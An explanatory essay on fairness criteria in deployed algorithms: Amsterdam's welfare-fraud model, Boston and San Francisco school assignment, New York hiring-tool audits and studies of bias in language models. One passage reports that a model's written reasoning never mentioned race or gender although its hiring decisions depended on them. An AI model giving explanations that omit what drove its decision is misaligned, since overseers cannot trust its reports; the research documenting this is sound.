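When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit her home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to eventually replace the caseworker's screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

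The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how it reaches each score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model therefore learned to predict a proxy, whether city staff had judged a case worth investigating, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. The cases were also unusual, because staff had labelled more than half of them worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

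### Which errors to equalize

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results by nationality. The last column names the fairness criterion the model would meet if the figures in that row were equal across groups.

| Share | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Demographic parity |
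| Flagged applicants who didn't need investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% | Predictive parity |
| Applicants who didn't need investigating but whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% | Half of equalized odds |
| Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | The city's choice |

The model was biased against Dutch applicants under predictive parity, because flags on them were more often wrong, but it was biased against non-Dutch applicants under the other three measures.

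The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share. Officials had considered how unjustified investigations affect people and wanted to distribute that burden evenly. They thought predictive parity was too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the predictions.

However, a model can pass the city's test even if applicants who don't need investigating are more likely to be flagged in one group than in another. A group's false positive share is its false positive rate multiplied by the share of its members who don't need investigating. The figures in the table imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of the others didn't need investigating. If the city had equalized the false positive share at 14%, the model would have flagged about 26% of the Dutch applicants who didn't need investigating and 35% of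 the non-Dutch ones.

### From reweighting to the pilot

To test the first model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-investigated the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

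The city then reweighted the training data to correct for nationality. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom merited investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The designers can count each Western applicant who merited investigation as 1.25 cases and each who didn't as 0.83, then swap those weights for non-Western applicants. After weighting, half the cases in each group merit investigation, so the model is less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of risk.

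In testing, this almost eliminated the gap in false positive shares by nationality. But the gap in predictive parity and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants both grew substantially. Lighthouse describes trade-offs between criteria as mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong. The incompatibility results show that no model can close every gap at once when base rates differ, but if a model is bad enough, it can still be changed to narrow all of them.

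Internal tests encouraged city staff, suggesting that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, stated that the model also treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse, but from April to July according to the register. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It led to more investigations, but these were barely more likely to find a problem than those that caseworkers ordered.

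The city had also measured its caseworkers' errors before introducing the model, which few governments do. The table shows which group received more wrongful flags at each stage.

| | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

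In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The project's manager had wanted about another year of testing. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the city abandoned the project in autumn 2024.

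The city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that going back was also a decision, and that the concerns about layered biases in the model applied to caseworkers too.

### Why the bias reversed

The reported bias in the pilot was in the model's own flags, so there is little evidence that people made a fair algorithm unfair. According to the register, an enforcement officer checked each flagged application before anyone began a full investigation, and staff could also refer applications that the model hadn't flagged. These steps might have made the final decisions more or less fair, but they couldn't change whom the model had flagged.

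Staff could also have affected the results through their own judgments, because a flag counted as wrong only if they decided the application didn't need investigating. If they cleared women and Dutch applicants more readily, the model would appear to flag those groups wrongly more often. That might explain why the pilot and the caseworkers show the same pattern. But staff also judged the flags in the earlier test, where the pattern was the opposite, so this explanation works only if their habits changed. Applicants could have learned to game the model, but neither Lighthouse nor the city reports any sign of this.

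The live applicants differed from the training cases, which explains part of the failure. Lighthouse suggests that the model flagged too many people because its threshold was too low for a population in which far fewer needed investigating. People set that threshold and could easily have reduced the excess by raising it.

But the lower base rate doesn't readily explain the reversal by nationality. In the earlier example, the model flags 26% of the Dutch applicants who don't need investigating and 35% of the non-Dutch ones. If 93% of live applicants in both groups don't need investigating and these rates stay the same, the false positive shares rise from 14% in both groups to about 25% for Dutch applicants and 32% for non-Dutch applicants. That would be a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the pilot found the reverse. Something else must have changed, perhaps the kinds of people within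 each group who applied.

The gender gap may be due to chance. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 18.3%. That 3.3-point difference would have a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so it could be noise. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the difference would be 6.6 points with a margin of 4.6, which is harder to attribute to chance. Testing for bias across eight demographic characteristics also makes it more likely that at least one gap will appear by chance.

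The accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened the applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article says a person reviewed each one alongside the model. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city couldn't compare the two. A comparison would have helped show whether the applicants had changed or only the model's performance had. Lighthouse calls the deterioration "difficult to attribute", which seems right. The mismatch between training and live cases probably caused the excess flags. The cause of the reversal is unknown, and there's no good evidence that it was steering.

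### The objections of welfare clients

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed Smart Check from the start. City staff presented the plan to it in autumn 2021. Its criticism persuaded them to use fewer variables and leave out age, but the council didn't accept the revised plan either. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that using an algorithm on everybody was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

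Equalizing errors does not answer this objection. Until 2007, the city's policy was to visit every applicant at home. That policy satisfied demographic parity and equalized odds perfectly, because every applicant in every group faced an investigation whether or not she had done anything wrong. Welfare clients might understandably still consider it unfair.

Henk Kroon, who assists welfare clients, feared that officials would hide behind "digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave migrant women, or those in particular postcodes, worse off. He also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

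The project's manager, Paul de Koning, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system. They had reason to be, since a national algorithm for childcare benefits had contributed to wrongful fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. When the pilot failed, Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said that the possibility of a discriminatory computer system was one of the reasons her group hadn't wanted it. She added that they had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

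### Deferred acceptance

Cities that let families choose among public schools need a way to ration places at the popular ones. Each family ranks the schools it wants. Each school has an order of priority, which might put siblings of current pupils first and use lottery numbers to break ties. An algorithm combines the two. Boston adopted one called deferred acceptance in 2005, and Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2013), in *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston*, set out how it works:

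1. Every pupil applies to her first choice. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
2. Every rejected pupil applies to the next school on her list. Each school compares its new applicants with those it is holding, keeps the ones with the highest priority and rejects the rest.
3. The second step repeats until no school rejects anybody. The provisional places then become final.

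Suppose Oak, Pine and Elm have one place each. Ana and Ben both want Oak, then Pine, then Elm. Cleo wants Pine, then Oak, then Elm. Oak's order of priority is Ben, Cleo, Ana, and Pine's is Ana, Cleo, Ben. In the first round, Oak holds Ben and rejects Ana, while Pine holds Cleo. Ana then applies to Pine, which takes her and rejects Cleo. Cleo applies to Oak, which keeps Ben, so she ends up at Elm.

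Cleo may envy Ana, but Ana has higher priority at Pine. Deferred acceptance guarantees no justified envy, meaning that no pupil would rather attend a school that admitted someone with lower priority there. This holds because a school rejects a pupil only when it is full of applicants with higher priority, and it replaces those applicants only with others whose priority is higher still.

The algorithm also guarantees that no pupil can get a better place by submitting a false ranking. Boston's earlier system did not, because it made places final in every round. Under that system, Cleo would have kept Pine, and Ana would have ended up at Elm because she ranked Oak first. A shrewd parent would have told Ana to rank Pine first. Under deferred acceptance, ranking Oak first doesn't hurt her chance of getting Pine, so a family that knows the tricks has no advantage over one that doesn't.

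The absence of justified envy is a formal fairness criterion for individuals, but it takes the priorities as given. If a city gave top priority to the children of its richest residents, deferred acceptance would carry out that policy, and nobody's envy would count as justified.

### Boston's walk zones

In 1999 Boston stopped using race to assign school places, and its residents disagreed over whether to replace it with neighbourhood schools or free choice. The school committee compromised by giving children in a school's walk zone, the area around it, priority for half its places and opening the other half to everyone. Neighbourhood children's share of places at popular schools stayed at around half, though they might have been expected to get well over half because they could win some of the open places too.

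*Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018) traced the puzzle to the order in which the system filled places. Its example has 100 places, but four are enough to show the effect. Suppose two are reserved for walk-zone children and two are open. Four walk-zone children (W) and four others (N) apply, and the lottery ranks them W1, N1, W2, N2, W3, N3, W4, N4.

| Rule | Children admitted | From the walk zone |
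|---|---|---|
| No priority for anyone | W1, N1, W2, N2 | 2 of 4 |
| Reserved places first | W1 and W2, then N1 and N2 | 2 of 4 |
| Open places first | W1 and N1, then W2 and W3 | 3 of 4 |

Boston filled the reserved places first, with W1 and W2, who had good lottery numbers and would have got in anyway. The remaining walk-zone children had worse numbers than N1 and N2, so they lost the open places to them. If the school fills the open places first, W1 takes one of those, which leaves a reserved place for W3, who would not get in without it.

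Dur and colleagues tested this on Boston's applications from 2009 to 2012. Among 8,333 applicants to the youngest grade they studied, 47.2% got a place at a school in their walk zone. Without any walk-zone priority, the figure would have been 46.2%. Filling the open places first would have raised it to 54.8%, and giving walk-zone children priority for every place would have raised it to 57.4%. Boston's 50% reserve had about the same effect as a reserve of 5 to 10% with the open places filled first.

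Bad lottery numbers were only part of the problem. When the researchers simulated a separate lottery for the open places, the walk-zone share rose only to 48.4%. Many walk-zone children had already taken reserved places, so children from elsewhere outnumbered the remaining walk-zone children.

The cause is much clearer here than in Amsterdam because the researchers could rerun the algorithm with the same rankings and lottery numbers and change only the order of the places. Holding the rankings fixed was reasonable because families had no incentive to misreport them under either order.

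The policy failed without anyone having to override or game the algorithm. Deferred acceptance kept both its guarantees, and walk-zone children had priority for half the places, as the policy promised. The order in which the places were filled looked like a technical detail, and its effect surprised even the researchers. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a review of the field, confirms the finding and notes that discussions of assignment systems often leave this order implicit. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) dates the flaw to 2005 to 2013 and says it's unclear whether Boston's earlier system also had it.

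Revealing the mistake didn't restore the compromise. Supporters of neighbourhood schools were upset to learn that their priority had had almost no effect, while supporters of choice wanted to keep the existing order or abolish the priority. The superintendent, Carol Johnson, proposed abolishing it, partly because a new system would already limit families to schools fairly close to home. That policy took effect for the 2013–14 school year.

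### San Francisco's lottery

San Francisco's neighbourhoods are segregated, so neighbourhood schools were segregated too. In 2011 the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) introduced a system that let families rank any of the district's elementary schools. It gave priority first to siblings of current pupils, then to children from the areas with the lowest test scores. The district hoped to reduce racial isolation and give disadvantaged children access to better schools.

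The plan used top trading cycles, an alternative to deferred acceptance. Under this method, pupils in effect swap their priorities. If Dan has top priority at Oak but prefers Pine, and Eve has top priority at Pine but prefers Oak, they trade. Here, too, nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, and no further trade could make one pupil better off without harming another. But the method allows justified envy, because Finn could have higher priority than Dan at Pine and still lose the place to him.

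Families may never have had these guarantees. The economist Alvin Roth, whose colleagues designed the plan, discussed the problem after the first assignments in a blog post, *School choice in San Francisco, reports on first year* (Roth, 2012). He complained that district staff had programmed the design themselves after the school board adopted it, and had kept the details secret. The district's brief description made him doubt that families could safely rank schools honestly, but the description was too incomplete for him to be sure.

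Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, examined how families used the system. They interviewed 13 parents, analysed 12 Reddit discussions and studied the rankings of 4,594 kindergarten applicants from 2017. They conclude that the system failed because its designers made unrealistic assumptions about families.

The designers had assumed that families would know which schools they preferred, but the district had 72 elementary programmes, and information about them was scattered across many sources. One parent compared the school tours to a full-time job. Parents relied on one another's opinions and on test scores, which closely track a school's resources and its pupils' backgrounds. Some parents on Reddit said that wealthier families dismissed good schools because of racist and classist stereotypes.

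Parents also didn't trust the procedure enough to stop looking for tricks. None of the 13 felt they clearly understood it. Many believed that "the lottery" was mostly or entirely random, although it only broke ties between children with the same priority. One parent had heard from some people that it was best to list as many schools as possible, and from others to list just two. If Roth's suspicion was right, parents who looked for tricks may not have been foolish.

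Children from the low-scoring areas ranked 5.5 schools on average, compared with 11.6 for other children. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this gap may reflect more strategic behaviour among privileged families. They also give a simpler explanation, that children with this priority had little reason to write a long list because 96% of them got their first choice. Listing extra schools is a sensible precaution for anyone less sure of a place, and isn't in itself a misreport.

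Only 58% of children without the priority got their first choice, so by that measure the system strongly favoured disadvantaged children. The schools where children enrolled are more revealing. Children with the priority went to schools where an average of 45% of third-graders met the state's standard in English, compared with 57% at the schools other children attended. This was still an improvement on their neighbourhood schools, where the average was 32%.

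Practical constraints probably explain part of the remaining gap. One parent without a car told the researchers that the district had suggested a school three blocks uphill for a kindergartner with special needs. A family in that position may rank a nearer school first and get it, which counts as a success for the algorithm. But the data can't show which families couldn't reach a high-scoring school and which preferred another kind. Some parents want their child to have classmates from a similar background, and an advisory council of African American parents had raised concerns about racism in the district's diverse classrooms.

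An algorithm that satisfies preferences also can't integrate schools if families' preferences split along group lines. Suppose all the families in one group rank Oak first, all the families in the other rank Pine first, and both schools have enough places. Everyone gets their first choice, nobody has justified envy or a reason to lie about their preferences, and the schools are completely segregated.

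In December 2018 the school board voted to replace the system, after finding that segregation had increased since its introduction and that many parents were unhappy. Many schools were more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them, which suggests that choice worsened segregation, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Parents near popular schools also complained that neighbourhood priority didn't guarantee a place, because some schools had fewer places than there were children in their attendance areas.

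Robertson and colleagues' account is strongest on how the system confused educated, motivated parents. All 12 interviewees who gave their background lived in a household where at least one parent had a bachelor's degree, and none identified as Black. The researchers acknowledge that their sample had too few low-income, Black and Hispanic families, whom the priority was mostly meant to help. Their explanation of those families' choices therefore rests on application data and other research.

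### What replaced San Francisco's system

In 2020, San Francisco's school board approved a plan that would have let families choose among the 10 to 12 schools in their zone. But SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025) announced that the district would not introduce the plan for 2026–27 as intended, and would keep using citywide choice.

On 13 October 2026 the board changed direction again, voting 5–2 for a neighbourhood-based system, although parents had given more support to an alternative that preserved more choice (Maxwell, 2026, *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*). Under the approved plan, SFUSD would guarantee every family a place at a school near home, and families could still apply to citywide programmes such as language schools. Two weeks later, *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* (Boehm, 2026) reported that many families doubt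 the plan will work.

The new plan gives families the predictability many wanted, but it ties school places more closely to where people live, which was the source of the segregation the lottery was meant to reduce. Research published a few weeks after the vote suggests that the district had other options. *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026) quotes the summary of a study by Lo and co-authors, who had worked with the district since 2019 and used families' past applications to simulate different policies.

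In the simulations, zones with reserved places could reduce the concentration of minority pupils in high-poverty schools and keep children close to home, but would restrict choice. Citywide choice with reserved places and priority by distance could reduce segregation further, but families would find it harder to predict where their children would go. No policy was best on every measure. The results depend on families continuing to choose schools much as they did in the past, and a new system might change how they choose.

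The district says the October vote sets a direction but is not the final policy. It plans to introduce the new system in the 2028–29 school year, a decade after the board voted to replace the old one.

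## Audits of hiring tools and language models

An audit runs a system on chosen inputs, or collects its outputs from past use, and computes a criterion on the results. Amsterdam audited Smart Check this way before and during its pilot. Auditors can also submit the same application twice with only the name changed, which is impossible with a judge or caseworker.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

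The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it as

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If every group has a ratio of 1, the tool satisfies demographic parity. The calculation uses no data on who would do the job well, so it can't test for equal opportunity, equalized odds or predictive parity.

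American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

The ratio also doesn't show whom the employer hires. Suppose the employer interviews everyone the tool advanced, then hires 10 of the 50 men and 4 of the 40 women. The employer has hired 4% of female applicants and 10% of male applicants, a ratio of 0.4, but the tool's ratio is still 0.8. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. The tool's audit may therefore not show whether recruiters override it in a discriminatory pattern.

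For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 from each group score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them come from the first group, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that the median measure can't reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the distribution. They worked at Holistic AI, a company that conducts these audits.

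The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the score and the recruiter's opinion equal weight is exempt. This exemption makes sense only if the recruiter's opinion is independent of the score, but in the American recruitment experiment, people often copied the AI's recommendations.

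### What employers published

Gerchick and colleagues spent about 18 months searching for audits and found 116, in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. The others may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. But it was often impossible to tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. The rules let auditors pool records from several employers and use test data if there aren't enough records. In some cases the test data were scores from a random-number generator.

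The ratios are even less certain because 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants hadn't stated their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%. If the tool advanced them all, it would be 90 out of 150, or 60%. With men's rate still at 50%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

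Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants have the same demographic mix as the others. Neither number is an estimate of how many tools fail the four-fifths rule.

The New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

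### Disparities hidden by pooling

Even with full compliance, pooling complete data can hide discrimination. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applications went through pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 got a recommendation.

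The researchers' data covered recommendations from December 2018 to December 2022. They first pooled all the positions, as pymetrics had done in its own research, then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

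| | Asian applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled (white applicants: 58.3%) | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 18.5% | 30.7% |

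If applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have succeeded. Stanford HAI's public summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions. The correct figure is 31%, because 26% is the share of applications, not applicants.

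Stanford HAI explains the discrepancy with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job, and the tool recommends 50 of the white applicants for each. If it recommends 70 Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30 for finance jobs, the ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 1 for both kinds of job combined but 0.6 for finance.

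It seems more likely that milder disparities in some positions diluted severe ones in others than that two opposite biases cancelled out. Before the correction for multiple tests, 136 positions had adverse impact against Black applicants and only 17 had it against white applicants.

The finding is especially relevant to formal guarantees because pymetrics tried to prevent adverse impact in every model it built. An earlier study, which pymetrics funded, inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had trained them with a constraint against adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues don't establish why disparities still appeared. The applicants may have differed from the people on whom pymetrics had tested the model, as happened in Amsterdam.

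The study can't show whether rejected applicants would have done the job well, or whom the employers eventually hired. Some clients divided the scores into three or five tiers instead of using a yes or no. The researchers treat a missing recommendation as a rejection because the average position had 2,404 applications, too many for people to read. About 60% of applicants hadn't reported their race, which the researchers think led them to underestimate the total adverse impact.

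They recommend that auditors test each position separately, as American guidelines on employment discrimination already do. The worked example in New York's rules instead pools data from several employers. An audit of pymetrics that followed this example would have reported ratios above 0.8 for every racial group. In an interview with Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana warned that the employer, not the vendor, is legally exposed.

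Testing each position separately would still miss people whom the same vendor's models reject repeatedly. Among applicants to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate of 42% would have made that figure roughly 3%. Such repeated rejection could happen even if every position had an impact ratio of 1, because the ratio compares groups and doesn't measure individuals' results across applications.

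### Group criteria and general-purpose models

An auditor of a hiring tool knows what the tool is for, but a general-purpose language model can also draft emails, answer medical questions and write software. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that such a model can't satisfy a group fairness criterion across all its uses.

A criterion such as equalized odds needs a defined population, an outcome and a set of groups. A court can specify all three for a tool that predicts reoffending in one county, but a language model has no single target population, and its training text isn't a database of people with known outcomes. Anthis and colleagues also cite a proof by Lechner and co-authors (2021) that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population someone might apply it to.

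The relevant groups also change with the task. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, but a doctor may need it to consider pregnancy. Removing gender information from the model could make it fairer in lending but worse in medicine. Developers also can't simply withhold sensitive information during training, because ordinary writing is full of it and models can infer much of the rest.

Combining fair models can produce an unfair system. Suppose two screening models each approve 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and the employer interviews only people whom both approve. If the models approve the same 50 men but overlap on only 25 women, twice as many men as women get interviews. Each model has an impact ratio of 1, but the combination has a ratio of 0.5.

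Anthis and colleagues propose three remedies. Developers should share information about how people use their models, so that outsiders can test realistic cases. Evaluators should work with the people affected to adapt fairness criteria to particular uses and the harms that could result. Because nobody could do this by hand for every use, researchers should develop AI systems that generate tests and help judge the results, while watching for bias in those systems.

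The word "impossibility" in the title overstates the argument. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't developed their claims mathematically and that new frameworks might avoid the problems. They argue convincingly against a general certificate of fairness for a language model. But a bank that keeps the model, the instructions and the applicant population constant can compute every criterion in the lending example, and their proposal for context-specific tests depends on being able to do this.

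They also suggest that models may eventually be able to follow a general command to be fair in any context. Other researchers have tested simpler versions of this idea.

### Anti-bias instructions in realistic hiring prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models pairs of résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, and asked the models whether to interview each candidate. This tests whether those signs change the decision, not whether the model satisfies demographic parity.

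The researchers tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. These nearly eliminated the measured bias in simple prompts. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions in place, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11.

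Commercial models reacted too. With details about Meta in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that last test, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

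Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but the bias persisted after they removed those statements. The models' written reasoning didn't help detect it. In one test, the researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

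A change inside the models worked better. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. For each model, the researchers compared average activations for text about different groups and found a direction, u, along which they differed. They then adjusted every activation v while the model was running:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If text about men averages 3 and text about women averages 1, the adjustment sets both to 2. The model can then no longer use that signal to tell the two groups apart, though it might still have other signals.

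This method kept bias below 2.5 points in every setting tested, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group, even though the researchers had found the directions using different text. The four models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge test.

The evidence for this method comes only from open models, namely Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. An employer that rents a closed model usually can't change its activations. The tests also left out detailed job descriptions and compared only Black with white candidates and men with women. An employer could turn the method on only for screening résumés, which partly answers the objection that removing information about gender makes a model worse at other tasks.

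### Instructions that users can't see

Many companies build products on someone else's language model by adding a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users normally can't see. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested whether information about a user has a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. They used 50 demographic descriptions and six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B.

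In the first experiment, each model described all 50 groups to users from each group, and the researchers measured how much the negativity of a description varied with the user's identity. It varied more when the system prompt stated the identity than when the user did, except in GPT-4o-mini, where there was almost no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest difference. It described centrists as defenders of economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but gave a neutral account of centrists' views when users identified themselves as socialists.

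In the second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in scenarios such as organ transplants. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, an explicit identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the model's usual order than one in the user's message did. In one example, when the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second- and third-ranked transplant patients and switched to a caricature of Black American speech.

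But the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. That extra instruction could account for much of the effect, so the experiments don't isolate the influence of position. They do show that a plausible system prompt can change how a model treats people. Neumann and colleagues recommend including system prompts in audits, which would require companies to disclose them to the auditor.

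### Tests from 2026

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their names were typical of Black or white Americans. A similar test for gender covered thirteen of the models. The table shows the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points.

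| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one to significantly favour white candidates or men. The later models either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did by 0.70 points and GLM-5.1 by 1.60. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but a single model is weak evidence about the earlier generation.

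Names can change individual decisions even when the average gap is small. GPT-5.4-mini's racial gap amounts to about 34 pairs out of 24,024. Yet every model released since 2024, including this one, made different decisions about the two candidates in at least 547 pairs. Most of these differences cancelled out across the sample, but some candidates still lost interviews because of their names.

All fourteen models received the same prompt, so the study can't show how other instructions would have changed the results. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) varied the prompt in 22 superficial ways and ran each version five times, on models including Qwen3 4B and 30B. Prompt choice explained more of the variation in fairness scores than random differences between runs did. In several categories, changing the prompt reversed the direction of the measured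 bias. *Position* (2026) concludes that a reported fairness gap can't be reproduced or compared with others unless researchers disclose the prompts and settings behind it.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found more stable results. It tested models that answer questions about images, and two rewordings of each question usually made little difference to fairness. Qwen2.5-VL was an exception on one set of photographs. But rewording a question such as whether someone has wavy hair is a much smaller change than adding details about a company's culture or telling a model to be highly selective.

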